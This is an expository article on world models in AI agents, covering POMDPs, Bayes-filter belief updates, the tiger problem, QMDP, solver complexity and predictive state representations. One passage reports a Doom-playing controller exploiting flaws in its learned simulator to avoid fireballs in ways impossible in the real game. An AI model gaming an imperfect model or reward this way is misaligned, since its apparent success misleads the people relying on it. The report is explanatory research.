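# World models in artificial agents: representing a partly observed environment and deciding with the representation

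## World models and partly observed environments

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a robot arm, a program that plays a video game, and a language model that operates a web browser. A world model is what an agent uses internally to estimate the current state of its surroundings and predict how they would change under different actions. The idea has roots in psychology, control engineering and reinforcement learning (the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards). Researchers still disagree about what the term should cover.

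An agent needs a world model mainly because it rarely receives all the information that matters. A delivery robot's camera cannot see around corners, and a program that books flights receives a page of results but not the airline's seat records. Both have to act on an estimate of what they cannot observe.

### The loop and its parts

Researchers describe the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. The agent receives an observation, which usually carries less information than the environment's full state. It then chooses an action, which helps determine the next state, and receives a new observation. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* defines the environment as everything outside the learner and decision maker. If the agent is a program controlling a robot, the robot's motors and battery are therefore part of the environment.

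Here, "state" means everything about the environment at one moment that affects what happens next, whether or not any sensor registers it. This includes the position and speed of every object and the charge left in a battery.

The standard formal description is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for it from operations research into AI. A POMDP has these parts:

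- S, the set of states the environment can be in
- A, the set of actions open to the agent
- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive
- P(s′ | s, a), the transition model: the probability that the next state is s′, given the present state s and the action a
- P(o | s), the observation model: the probability of observation o when the state is s
- R(s, a), the reward: a number that scores taking action a in state s
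- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

"Markov" refers to the transition model's assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. In one version, from the lecture slides *Partial Observability*, Sutton and Barto let the observation depend on the latest action as well as the state, which suits an agent that has to aim its own camera.

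The agent must act on its history, hₜ = (o₀, a₀, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which contains its observations so far and the actions between them, because it has no access to the state s. A policy is a rule for choosing actions from the history. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(aₜ | hₜ, g), the probability of each action given the history and the task g. The value of a situation under a policy is the discounted total of future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, averaged over the possible outcomes. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away adds 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. The agent's problem is to find a policy with high value.

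### Why one observation is not enough

Suppose two pucks slide along identical tracks, and a camera over each track takes one still picture a second. Both pucks are now at the 3-metre mark, the first moving right at a metre a second and the second moving left at the same speed. The two pictures are identical, yet a second later the first puck is at 4 metres and the second is at 2.

An agent has to put a catcher at one of those two marks. A policy that uses only the latest picture must treat both cases alike, so if they are equally common it catches half the pucks, and choosing at random does no better. An agent that also keeps the previous picture can find the velocity by subtracting the previous position from the present one. This gives +1 for the first puck, which was at 2 metres, and −1 for the second, which was at 4. The agent can then catch every puck with the same camera.

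In the notation above, the state is position and velocity, s = (x, v), and the observation is only the position x. Position alone is not a state, because two pucks with the same x but different velocities move to different places.

Two pictures are enough here only because the puck stays in view. If it slides behind a screen, the agent may need observations from many steps earlier. Zhu points out that history can matter even when the physical state is in full view, since past transitions help an agent work out which environment it is in. For example, an agent can tell an icy track from a felt one by watching pucks slow down for a few seconds. But the full history grows with every step, so practical agents usually replace it with a running summary. One such summary is the belief state, a probability distribution over the states the environment might be in.

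### What a world model does

An agent that observes only part of its environment can use a world model to estimate the present state from the history, predict how that state would change under different actions, and work out what it needs to know to decide, such as which of two actions is more likely to succeed.

Someone asks a kitchen robot for a mug. The cupboard is shut, but an hour ago the robot's camera recorded a person putting the mug away, so it is probably inside. Reaching past the glasses in front would probably knock one over, while moving them first would take longer but break nothing. The model can leave out the colour of the cupboard's back wall because it doesn't affect any of this.

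Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critiques of World Models*, express much the same division mathematically. An encoder turns observations into an internal estimate ŝ. A model then supplies p(ŝ′ | ŝ, a′), the probability of the next estimate given a proposed action a′. They use the name "world model" only for this second part. A critic scores the simulated outcomes against the goal, and the agent takes the action with the best score. *World Models* (September 2026), a survey of 322 sources, has a similar checklist for whether a learned system keeps the relevant state, predicts what would follow from an intervention, and makes those predictions available for choosing an action.

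A floor plan or a passive video predictor does only part of what a world model does. A floor plan shows where the cupboard is but not what happens when the robot's arm pulls the handle. A passive video predictor has learned how recorded scenes usually continue, so it may well turn a picture of the kitchen into a convincing clip of a door swinging open. But it has no input for the robot's action, so the robot cannot use it to compare opening the left door with opening the right. A realistic clip is poor evidence that a model can support such comparisons. According to *World Models*, the local realism of such systems has improved faster than their reliability about alternative actions, and a model can render a convincing future after losing track of something hidden.

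A hand-built simulator such as a physics engine predicts the effects of actions from equations that programmers wrote, but it can't determine the current state of the environment, so somebody has to enter where the mug and the glasses are. An agent that estimates those positions itself and then runs the engine has a world model with a hand-written transition model. Xing and colleagues treat the Go program AlphaGo as a special case, in which the rules of Go supply the transition model and the player can see the whole board.

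A policy takes a history and outputs an action, while a world model takes a history and a candidate action and outputs a forecast. A robot may learn from thousands of demonstrations to move glasses aside before reaching, without any component that forecasts the breakage it avoids. Its policy might still contain the forecast implicitly, and Zhu thinks that effective decision-making often requires this, but the good behaviour alone does not show that the forecast is there.

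### From Craik to learned simulators

The psychologist Kenneth Craik gave the classic statement of the idea in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He divided reasoning into translating an external process into symbols, deriving further symbols from those, and translating the result back into the world, as when an engineer uses calculations to choose a bridge design and then builds it. Machines already did something similar. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looks nothing like a tide but combines oscillations in the way a tide does. Shipbuilders designed the Queen Mary with a model in a tank because that was cheaper than experimenting with liners.

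Craik reasoned that an organism with a "small-scale model" of reality in its head could try out alternatives with little effort and react to situations before they arose. The model was to include the organism's "own possible actions", which several later definitions leave out. He warned that a working model differs from the thing it imitates and so must break down somewhere. He offered all this as a hypothesis and thought there was little physiological evidence for it.

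Machine-learning researchers turned the idea into working programs around 1990. Sutton's *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* (1990) described Dyna, a family of agent designs that alternated between working on the real environment and on a forward model learned along the way. On a navigation task, one version learned by trial and error while also learning what the paper already called "a world model" and using the changing model to plan routes. In the same year, Jürgen Schmidhuber used recurrent neural networks, which carry a memory from step to step, for a similar purpose.

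Nearly three decades later, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, set out to distil that early work into a simple agent that could learn from raw video frames. The agent has three parts. A vision network compresses each frame into a short list of numbers (32 for a car-racing game). A memory network takes that list, the current action and its own running memory, and outputs a probability distribution over the next list. A controller then sets the steering, accelerator and brake. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the vision and memory networks on 10,000 runs of random driving, with no information about reward. They kept the controller small, with 867 adjustable numbers compared with more than four million in the vision network.

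The racing results support the example of the pucks. When the controller received only the code for the current frame, the car wobbled, missed the sharper corners and scored 632 ± 251 over 100 trials. With the memory network's internal state added, it scored 906 ± 21, just above the average of 900 needed to solve the game. Some of that gap may come from the controller having more to compute with, since an extra layer raised the frame-only version's score to 788, though this was still well below 906.

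Their second experiment used a scenario from the shooting game Doom in which the player has to dodge fireballs for as long as possible. The controller trained entirely in a simulation of the game generated by the memory network, which now also predicted whether the player would die. In the real game, the resulting policy survived for about 1,100 time steps, and 750 counts as success.

In early attempts, though, the controller found movements that kept the simulated monsters from firing or put out fireballs as they formed, which no movement can do in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the simulation more random, through a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, the controller survived 2,086 of a possible 2,100 steps in simulation but 193 in the real game, slightly worse than a policy of random moves (210). At 1.15, it survived 918 steps in simulation and 1,092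 in the real game. At 1.30, the simulation was so hard that both scores were lower than at 1.15.

### The dispute over the term

In 2026 the term "world model" covers far more than these agents. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026), a June essay by the company's founder, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, sorts the systems by which part of the POMDP loop they output. Renderers output observations, as pixels for people to view. The essay puts text-to-video models in this group, along with Google's Genie 3, which generates frames in response to a user's controls. Simulators output state, meaning geometry and physics that other programs can compute with. Planners output actions. Li sees the three as projections of a single underlying understanding and thinks one model should eventually serve for all of them.

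The essay also ranks the simulator as the most consequential of the three. World Labs has an interest in that ranking because its model Marble generates 3D scenes with collision meshes that a physics engine can use. Its *Research & Insights* page also lists the release of a next-generation model, Atlas, in November. The taxonomy works well for sorting products, but it is less suitable as a definition because its planner category includes models that map camera images and an instruction directly to motor commands. In POMDP terms, such a model is a policy.

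*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, published in July 2026 by the Physical Intelligence Team at the Shanghai AI Laboratory, raises a different objection, that the taxonomy classifies what one can decode from an internal representation without defining the representation itself. The same representation might yield pixels, state variables or proposed actions, depending on the query. The team instead defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under finite computing resources, with generation and simulation as by-products of compressing well.

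The objection seems fair, but the definition has its own gap: it doesn't specify what the compression should keep. On its own, it seems to include GraphCast, a weather model that forecasts the atmosphere but chooses no actions. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* applies a stricter standard than its headline definition. It denies that GraphCast is an "agentic" world model because GraphCast chooses no actions, and elsewhere it asks for inference about hidden state and predictions that depend on the agent's action.

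Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, uses "world model" to mean something that enables an agent "to predict the consequences of its own actions". He gave this definition on a podcast quoted in ABC News' *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (2026), where he also said that the term is quickly becoming a buzzword. In a talk covered by Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he explained that the model predicts the next state from the current state and an imagined action, and that the agent can then plan with the predictions. LeCun, too, has a stake in the matter, as executive chairman of AMI Labs, which has raised over $1 billion to build such models.

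Xing and colleagues hold a very similar view, although they sharply criticise the designs that LeCun favours, which predict abstract representations instead of pixels. For them, a world model simulates the possibilities on which an agent could act, so that it can be used for thought experiments. They do not count video generators such as Sora and Veo as world models, because each produces a fixed course of events and offers no way to try a different action. Although the two camps disagree about nearly every aspect of how to build a world model, both want it to predict the next state from the present state and an action.

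Some papers still use "world model" more loosely. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes a definition that requires only persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of the entities in some part of the world, which a well-kept map would satisfy. *World Models* (2026), a June survey with the same short title as the September one, found no universally accepted definition. It proposes separate names for predictive world models, which forecast states under actions and support decisions, and generative world simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and may allow no control. *WorldFoundry* (2026), from November, requires state inference, forward simulation and futures that depend on the action, which nearly matches the earlier list of three jobs.

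From here on, "world model" has the agent-centred sense, with all three jobs included, partly because a looser sense would settle some of the hardest questions by definition. Zhu, for instance, counts any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics in support of understanding, prediction or decisions. By that definition almost every capable network has a world model, which leaves little to ask about whether capable agents need one. The narrower sense also does not depend on what a system outputs or what its builders intended. A video generator qualifies if it takes the agent's action as an input, keeps track of what has gone off screen and gives the agent forecasts it can use to choose actions. A network that nobody designed to predict anything also qualifies if its internal activity does the same jobs.

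## Belief states: tracking what cannot be seen

An agent that keeps a belief state can update it after each action and observation, then discard both. The update procedure, called the Bayes filter, needs only the POMDP's transition model and observation model.

### Predict, then correct

Let b(s) be the probability that the agent currently gives to state s, and suppose it takes action a. Before any new observation arrives, it can work out the chance that the environment is now in state s′ by adding up all the ways of getting there:

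b̄(s′) = Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

This is the prediction step. Then observation o arrives, and the agent corrects the prediction with Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = P(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / P(o | b, a)

The update shifts probability toward states that made o likely and away from states that made it unlikely. The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all s′, which equals the probability the agent would have assigned to o just before observing it. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. This version of the observation model depends on the action as well as the state.

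In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, a robot is in a corridor of four cells, with its goal in the third, and it can detect only whether it is at the goal. When it tries to move east, it succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise goes west, and a wall stops it at either end. At first, it is equally likely to be in any of the three cells without the goal. It then tries to move east twice and does not find the goal.

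| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Goal | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting belief | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0 | 0.333 |
| Prediction after moving east | 0.067 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.300 |
| Correction: no goal | 0.100 | 0.450 | 0 | 0.450 |
| After a second move, still no goal | 0.100 | 0.164 | 0 | 0.736 |

Although every observation has been blank, the robot can now be fairly confident that it is at the east end. If it had started in cell 1 or cell 2, it would probably have reached the goal within two moves east. Not observing the goal is therefore evidence of where the robot is, but only when combined with a model of what moving east does.

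A filter needs both the prediction step and the correction step to keep its beliefs accurate. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a filter that supplies beliefs to a language model. It reports that an earlier version of the algorithm skipped the prediction step, which made its beliefs wrong whenever an action could change the state. If a filter skips the correction step instead, observations cannot change its beliefs.

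### Why the belief is enough

A belief discards much of the history, including the order of the observations. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Hauskrecht, 2000) sets out when a summary can safely replace the full history. The summary must give the same probabilities as the full history for the current state and for the next observation after any action. The agent must also be able to update the summary using only the latest action and observation.

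A belief state meets the first condition by definition. It meets the second because past events can affect the next observation only through the present state, and the Bayes filter updates the belief.

Suppose two different histories lead to the same belief b. Any action a then has the same expected reward after both, Σₛ b(s) R(s, a). Each possible observation following a also has the same probability after both and leads to the same new belief, so the same reasoning applies at every later step. Every plan therefore has the same expected future reward after both histories, and an agent that remembered everything could do no better than one that kept only the belief. In this sense, the belief is a sufficient statistic for acting.

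Hauskrecht notes an exception for systems with delays, where an observation or a command takes a few steps to arrive. If two commands are still on their way to a remote rover, its position is not enough to predict what it will do next. The remedy is to include the commands in transit in the state, which is defined as everything that affects what happens next.

Sufficiency turns the POMDP into a different kind of problem. The agent cannot observe the environment's state, but it always has access to its own belief, so it can treat the belief as the state of a new, fully observed decision problem. The value of acting as well as possible from belief b is then

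V(b) = maxₐ [ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ Σₒ P(o | b, a) V(b′) ]

where b′ is the belief that the filter produces from b, a and o. The first term is the immediate reward, and the second averages over the beliefs the agent might hold next. Two hidden states already give infinitely many beliefs, one for each probability between 0 and 1, so the new problem is fully observed but much larger.

Hauskrecht credits the use of beliefs as sufficient summaries to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). In *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), Smallwood and Sondik showed that the infinite set of beliefs can be handled because, with a finite number of steps left, V is made of finitely many flat pieces that together form a convex surface.

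A plan specifies a first action and what to do after each possible observation. If the true state is s, the plan's expected total reward is α(s). For an agent with belief b, the plan's value is the average Σₛ b(s) α(s), which plots as a straight line when there are two states. The agent picks the plan with the highest value at its current belief, so V follows the highest line at each point. The resulting curve sags in the middle, where the agent is most uncertain, and rises towards the ends.

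### The tiger problem

The standard small example comes from Kaelbling and colleagues. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100. The agent can also listen, for a reward of −1, and it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time. In the simplest version, opening a door ends the game and there is no discounting.

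Listening doesn't move the tiger, so the prediction step leaves the belief unchanged and only the correction step alters it. Each sound multiplies the odds in favour of its side by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. From even odds, one sound on the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 0.85. A second raises it to 0.970 and a third to 0.995. A sound on the right cancels one on the left, so the belief depends only on the difference between the two counts. For example, left, left, right gives the same belief as a single left.

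If the agent gives probability p to the tiger being on the left, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. This is −45 when p is 0.5 and becomes positive only when p exceeds 0.909. The table compares rules of the form "listen until one side leads by n, then open the other door".

| Lead before opening | Belief | Value of opening at that point | Average number of sounds | Value of the whole rule |
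|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | 6.7 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.995 | 9.4 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | 9.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |

On average, the agent needs more sounds than the lead because some of them cancel. Each sound moves the count towards the true side by an average of 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.7. The count ends at n in the right direction with probability p and at n in the wrong direction otherwise, so its average final value is n(2p − 1). The agent therefore needs n(2p − 1)/0.7 sounds on average.

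The best rule is to wait until one door leads by three sounds. An agent that acted on the most probable state alone would treat a probability of 0.85 the same as one of 0.995, so it would open a door after the first sound and lose 7.5 on average. Kaelbling and colleagues therefore reject the most probable state as a summary.

In their own version, the tiger moves to a random door after each opening, the game continues, and later rewards count for less. The best rule is then to open a door at a lead of two. Waiting for a lead of three earns more per game, 5.2 instead of 4.0, but takes about 5.2 steps instead of 3.7, so it earns less per step. If the agent hears correctly only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five. They also found that the agent can carry out the finished policy by tracking the lead, without computing any probabilities, so someone inspecting it would find a small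 counter and no explicit belief.

### What information is worth

Listening doesn't open a door or move the tiger, so its value comes entirely from better choices later. The POMDP framework accounts for this value without a curiosity bonus. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that the framework doesn't separate actions that gather information from actions that change the world, since most do both. For example, a robot that drives forward and crashes also learns that it was in a dead end.

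The expected value of information is the average value of the agent's position after an observation, minus its value before. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) proves that it can never be negative. The agent could always ignore the observation and lose nothing on average, so choosing the best action given the observation must be at least as good. The result also follows from the sagging shape of V. The possible new beliefs after an observation average to the old belief, and on such a curve the average height of the new points is never below the height of the old one.

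An observation can be worth nothing to an agent even if making it carries no penalty. Suppose the agent has heard the tiger once on the left, so it assigns probability 0.85 to the tiger being there, and it must open a door after one more sound. If the next sound is also on the left, the agent opens the right-hand door, which has an expected reward of 6.7. If the sound is on the right, the odds are even again and either door has an expected reward of −45. The first case has probability 0.745, so the average is −6.5, the same as for opening the right-hand door immediately. The extra sound can't improve the choice, because the right-hand door is at least as good as the other whatever the agent hears.

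The second sound becomes valuable if the agent can keep listening afterwards. At a belief of 0.85, listening until one side leads by three has an expected value of about 6.2 after subtracting the penalty for all further sounds, compared with −6.5 for opening now. A planner that evaluated each sound as if it had to decide immediately afterwards would miss this value entirely.

At a lead of three, opening at once is worth 9.4, and certainty would be worth 10. Even a perfectly reliable sound could add at most 0.6, which is less than the penalty of 1 for listening, so the agent should open. At a lead of two, certainty could add up to 3.3. Continuing to listen is worth 7.8 and opening 6.7, so the agent should wait for one more agreeing sound. Hauskrecht's example of a doctor managing a patient involves the same trade-off, but the disease may progress while the doctor waits for a test.

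### The QMDP shortcut

Calculating with every future belief is expensive, and QMDP is a popular way to avoid it. Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, introduced the method. It first solves the easier problem in which the agent can observe the state, which gives a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s and acting perfectly from then on. It then averages these values over the present belief and takes the action with the best average:

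Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

QMDP accounts for present uncertainty, so at even odds its agent will not open a door at random. But the values it averages come from agents that know where the tiger is and can choose their next move accordingly. *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) describes this as assuming that all partial observability disappears after a single step. The estimate is therefore never too low and often too high.

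In the one-shot tiger game, QMDP treats one imperfect sound as if it revealed the tiger's location, which would let the agent collect 10. It therefore values listening at −1 + 10 = 9 whatever the belief, although the true value at even odds is 5.2. It correctly values opening a door at 110p − 100, where p is the probability that the door is safe. Opening overtakes listening when p passes 0.991, so the agent listens until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other. This rule is optimal, despite the false assumption behind it.

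Arora and colleagues present the tiger problem as a case in which QMDP never listens, but by their own formula it would listen in a one-shot game. In their version, the prize is 100, hearing is perfect and listening subtracts 1 from the score, so listening scores 99 and opening a door at even odds scores 50.

Adding a third action, "wait", does expose the flaw. Waiting has a reward of 0, makes no sound and leaves the tiger in place. QMDP scores it at 0 + 10 = 10, since it assumes that the tiger's position will be known on the next step. Listening still scores 9, and opening scores less than 10 unless the agent is certain. The agent therefore waits, and because waiting changes nothing, it waits forever, with a total reward of 0 when 5.2 was available. Discounting wouldn't help, because waiting would still score 1 more than listening.

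The general fault is that QMDP places no value on gathering information, because it assumes the information will arrive anyway. In a second example from Arora and colleagues with the same structure, a drone searching for a car over a grid of nine cells can fly to a neighbouring cell for a penalty of 1, or climb to survey the whole grid for a penalty of 2. The climb looks like a waste if the planner assumes that the car's position is about to become known. QMDP works reasonably well when ordinary useful actions happen to reveal the state. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) calls any reduction in uncertainty under QMDP "merely incidental", which seems right, since the drone may learn something as it flies but QMDP never chooses a move for that purpose.

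### The cost of exactness

An exact solution has to compare plans that branch on every possible observation, and the number of plans grows very quickly with the number of steps. Hauskrecht counts the candidates at each stage by raising the previous number of plans to the power of the number of observations, then multiplying by the number of actions. The original tiger problem has three actions and two observations, which gives 3 plans for one step, 27 for two, 2,187 for three, more than 14 million for four and about 600 trillion for five.

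Most of these plans are useless because they are not the best choice for any belief. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five of the 27 two-step plans are best for some belief, and their "witness" algorithm searches for the useful plans directly instead of listing them all. But finding the useful plans is hard, and their number can grow very quickly.

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1987) showed in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* that an efficient general algorithm for finding the best policy with hidden states is unlikely to exist. When the agent can observe the state, the time needed to find the best policy grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. With hidden states and a finite horizon, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists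 expect such problems to take exponential time in the worst case.

Hauskrecht reports that the decision problem for discounted rewards is undecidable over an infinite horizon, where the number of steps has no limit. This means that no algorithm can settle every case, however long it runs. Approximation is still possible, because discounting makes rewards in the distant future almost worthless. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the value for a long enough finite horizon is as close as one likes to the infinite-horizon value. Computing such an approximation may take a long time, however. According to *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, fast algorithms that guarantee a policy within a fixed margin of the best are also unlikely to exist for several versions of the problem.

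These results all concern the worst case. *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles* (2022) studies environments whose observations always reveal a reasonable amount about the state. In these environments, the influence of old beliefs fades, so the agent can rely on a window of recent actions and observations. The resulting fully observed problem has quasi-polynomial size, which is larger than any polynomial but far smaller than an exponential. A robot with decent sensors may therefore face a much easier problem than the general theory suggests. A window of recent history works less well in the tiger game, because a sound heard long ago is as informative as one heard just now.

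The belief can also be too large to store. A building with 30 doors, each open or shut, has more than a billion states, and an exact belief needs a probability for each. In *Reinforcement Learning Using Approximate Belief States*, Rodriguez, Parr and Koller say that methods that learn policies from beliefs are limited because computing the beliefs is intractable. An agent may therefore need to approximate both the belief and the plan.

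### Approximating the belief

The Kalman filter assumes the state changes linearly and all the noise follows a bell curve. The belief is then also a bell curve, and the agent needs to store only its centre and spread. Suppose a robot predicts that it is 3.0 metres along a corridor, with a variance of 0.04, and a sensor with a variance of 0.01 reads 3.3. The filter weights each figure by the inverse of its variance, so the sensor gets 80% of the weight. The new estimate is 3.24 metres, and its variance falls to 0.008. When the assumptions hold, the Kalman filter is an exact Bayes filter and needs very little computation.

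A single bell curve cannot represent some ordinary kinds of uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues describe a robot that is almost sure it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A bell curve fitted to that belief would peak between the two locations, where the robot is unlikely to be.

A particle filter can represent such a belief as a collection of guesses, called particles, each of which is a complete possible state. To predict, it moves every particle to a next state drawn at random from the transition model. To correct, it weights each particle by the probability of the actual observation in that state, then draws a new collection in proportion to the weights. In the tiger game, a filter that starts with 500 particles on each side would hold about 850 on the left and 150 on the right after one sound on the left.

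A particle filter can lose track of unlikely possibilities. When the agent has heard four more sounds from the left than from the right, only about one particle in a thousand should remain on the right, and the random draw may well drop it. After that, no sound from the right can bring the possibility back, because the filter has no particles there to give weight to. Using more particles delays this loss, and some filters scatter a few particles at random to guard against it.

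### Approximating the plan

Point-based solvers save computation by ignoring beliefs that the agent is unlikely ever to hold. An agent that starts the tiger game at even odds can only reach beliefs that correspond to whole-number leads, such as 0.50, 0.85 and 0.970, so it doesn't need a plan for 0.62. Point-based value iteration picks a limited set of beliefs, often by simulating the agent and recording the beliefs it reaches, and keeps one best plan for each. Since the value of a plan is a straight line (or its equivalent in higher dimensions), each stored plan also gives a value for beliefs near the one it was chosen for. The number of plans cannot exceed the number of chosen beliefs, so it no longer grows out of control.

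POMCP (partially observable Monte Carlo planning) searches for an action while the agent is acting, and only for the agent's current belief. It needs a simulator that can produce a next state, an observation and a reward. It draws a possible state from the particles that represent the belief, simulates a sequence of actions and observations from there, and records the total reward. Repeating this many times builds a tree of action and observation sequences. The search tries actions more often if they have done well so far, but still tries the others occasionally. After the search, the agent takes the action with the highest average total reward. When the real observation arrives, the planner keeps the matching branch of the tree, and the simulated states that reached that branch become the new particles.

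For example, Chattopadhayay and Halder specify 10,000 simulations per decision and 256 particles for POMCP on their test problems.

POMCP also draws a definite state at the start of each simulation, much as QMDP assumes a known state, but the simulated agent can't use that knowledge because the tree branches only on actions and observations. A simulation with the tiger on the left and one with the tiger on the right follow the same branch until they produce different sounds, so the planner has to score each action by its average over both. Listening tends to separate them, which lets the planner open a different door in each, whereas waiting in silence keeps them together and gains nothing. With enough simulations, the averages reflect the benefit of listening.

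### A model given in advance

Chattopadhayay and Halder observe that point-based solvers, QMDP and POMCP all assume access to the transition and observation models, or at least to a simulator. The Bayes filter and its approximations need the same access. Kaelbling and colleagues start from "a complete and correct model of the world dynamics", and they explain why correctness matters. When the problem is restated in terms of beliefs, the agent seems to earn reward merely for believing that it is in a good state. This is harmless only because, under a correct model, a state to which the agent gives probability 0.995 is the true one in 99.5% of such cases.

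Suppose the tiger agent's hearing is 65% accurate but its model uses 85%. It listens until it has heard the tiger three more times on one side than on the other, then opens the other door. It calculates a 99.5% chance of being right, but it is right only 86% of the time. It also needs about seven sounds per game instead of four, because more of them cancel. It expects to gain 5.2 per game but loses about 12 on average. At 65% accuracy, no choice of lead makes a profit. The best is a lead of four, which loses 9.8, so an agent with the free "wait" action should wait instead of playing.

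The filter gives little warning of such errors. If an observation has zero probability under the model, the denominator in the correction step is zero and the calculation breaks down. Chattopadhayay and Halder's program logs this as a sign of a faulty model or an unexpected kind of observation. But hearing the tiger on the wrong side more often than expected is still possible under the model, so the filter keeps updating the agent's belief, and its confidence, after each sound. To notice the problem, the agent would have to treat the accuracy of its hearing as another unknown and estimate it from many games.

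A designer can write down the two models for a pair of doors, and perhaps for a well-mapped building. Nobody can list the states of a website or a kitchen full of people, let alone the probabilities, so an agent in such a setting has to learn from experience both its predictions and whatever it uses in place of the belief.

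## What a compressed state must preserve

An agent that replaces its history with a summary can discard most of its sensor data, but which data it can safely discard depends on what the summary is for.

Suppose a courier robot carries parcels around an office building. Its history contains information about which doors are locked, the colour of the walls in each room, and the programme on a television in the lobby. An encoder φ compresses the history h into a summary z = φ(h). In a learned model, z is a vector of numbers called the latent state.

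### Four standards

From most to least demanding, a summary can be enough to:

- predict all future observations: P(o′ | h, a) = P(o′ | z, a) for every history and action. The summary must also give the expected reward, and the agent must be able to compute the next summary from z, a and o′
- predict the reward and the next summary: E[r | h, a] = E[r | z, a] and P(z′ | h, a) = P(z′ | z, a)
- give the right values: if two histories have the same summary, Q\*(h, a) is the same after both for every action, where Q\*(h, a) is the expected total reward from taking a and then acting as well as possible
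- pick the right action: if two histories have the same summary, at least one action is best after both

Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, call the first three kinds of summary observation-predictive, self-predictive and Q\*-irrelevant. They prove that each kind implies the next and that the reverse can fail. A summary that preserves the right action values also meets the last standard, because histories with the same action values have the same best actions. The full history meets all four standards, so the useful question is how much smaller a summary can be and still meet each one.

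To predict what its camera will record, the courier has to remember the wall colours and whatever helps it guess the next television picture. A self-predictive summary can leave out both, as long as they affect neither the rewards nor anything else in the summary. *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case, in which the state has two parts that change independently once the action is fixed, and only one affects the reward. That part is enough to predict the reward and its own future, but not the rest of the agent's future observations.

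A summary can preserve values without predicting rewards. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, a parcel that earns a reward of 9 on delivery has the same value as one that earns 10 a step later, so a summary can treat them alike and still be wrong about the next reward. Choosing the right action requires even less information. If the left-hand door is the best route for both a parcel worth 10 and one worth 2, the robot can choose it without remembering which parcel it has.

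A summary that meets only the weakest standard may not hold enough information for the agent to keep it up to date. The one-shot tiger game has only three actions, so three labels would be enough to pick the right one. But if the current label is "listen" and the next sound comes from the left, the left side might now lead by one or by three, and the best action is different in each case. The agent therefore has to track the lead itself.

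Preserving only the values saves no memory in that game either. The value of opening a door changes whenever the belief changes, so a summary that gives the right values must determine the belief exactly. The less demanding standards save memory only when the environment contains something that doesn't matter for the task.

### States made of predictions

A compressed state can preserve what an agent needs to predict observations without representing hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State*, Littman, Sutton and Singh (2002) proposed a state that consists entirely of predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as pushing a door and seeing it open. The prediction is the probability of getting those observations in order if the agent takes those actions. A list of predictions is a predictive state representation, or PSR, if the agent can compute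 the probability of every other test from it.

Suppose an office door is either locked or unlocked. An unlocked door opens on 90% of pushes, while a locked door never opens. Whenever the door opens, it swings shut again before the next push. The tests "push, and it opens" and "push, and it stays shut" are enough here. If the door is equally likely to be locked or unlocked, their predicted probabilities are 0.45 and 0.55.

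The robot pushes, and the door stays shut. The new prediction for "opens" is the old probability of "stays shut, then opens" divided by the old probability of "stays shut". Only an unlocked door can produce that sequence, and it sticks on one push in ten, so the numerator is 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.045. Dividing by 0.55 gives 0.08. A Bayes filter gets the same answer by lowering the probability of "unlocked" from 0.5 to 0.09 and multiplying by 0.9, but the PSR contains no variable for the lock.

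The same two predictions are also enough to predict the results of longer tests. Suppose that, while the robot waits a minute, somebody locks an unlocked door with probability 0.1 or unlocks a locked one with probability 0.2. With the original predictions of 0.45 and 0.55, the probability that the door opens after the wait is 0.88 × 0.45 + 0.18 × 0.55 = 0.495. The weights 0.88 and 0.18 don't depend on the history.

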